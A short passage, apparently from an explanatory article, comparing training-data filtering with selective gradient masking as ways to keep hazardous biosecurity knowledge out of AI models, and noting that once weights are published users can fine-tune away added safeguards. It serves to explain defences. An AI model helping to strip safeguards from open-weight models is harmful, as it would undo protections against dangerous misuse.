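Anthropic makes a more practical objection to filtering, which it calls a blunt instrument because it produces one model with a fixed set of capabilities. A company that wanted one version for a vetted biosecurity laboratory and another for the public would have to train two models from scratch, at prohibitive cost for the largest ones. Confining the knowledge to a removable part of the weights, as selective gradient masking does, would let the company produce both versions from a single training run.

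A developer has fewer safeguards once a model's weights are published. The developer can't monitor searches or prompts, and users can fine-tune away anything added after training. The remaining protection is the model's missing knowledge and the time, text and expertise needed to replace it.
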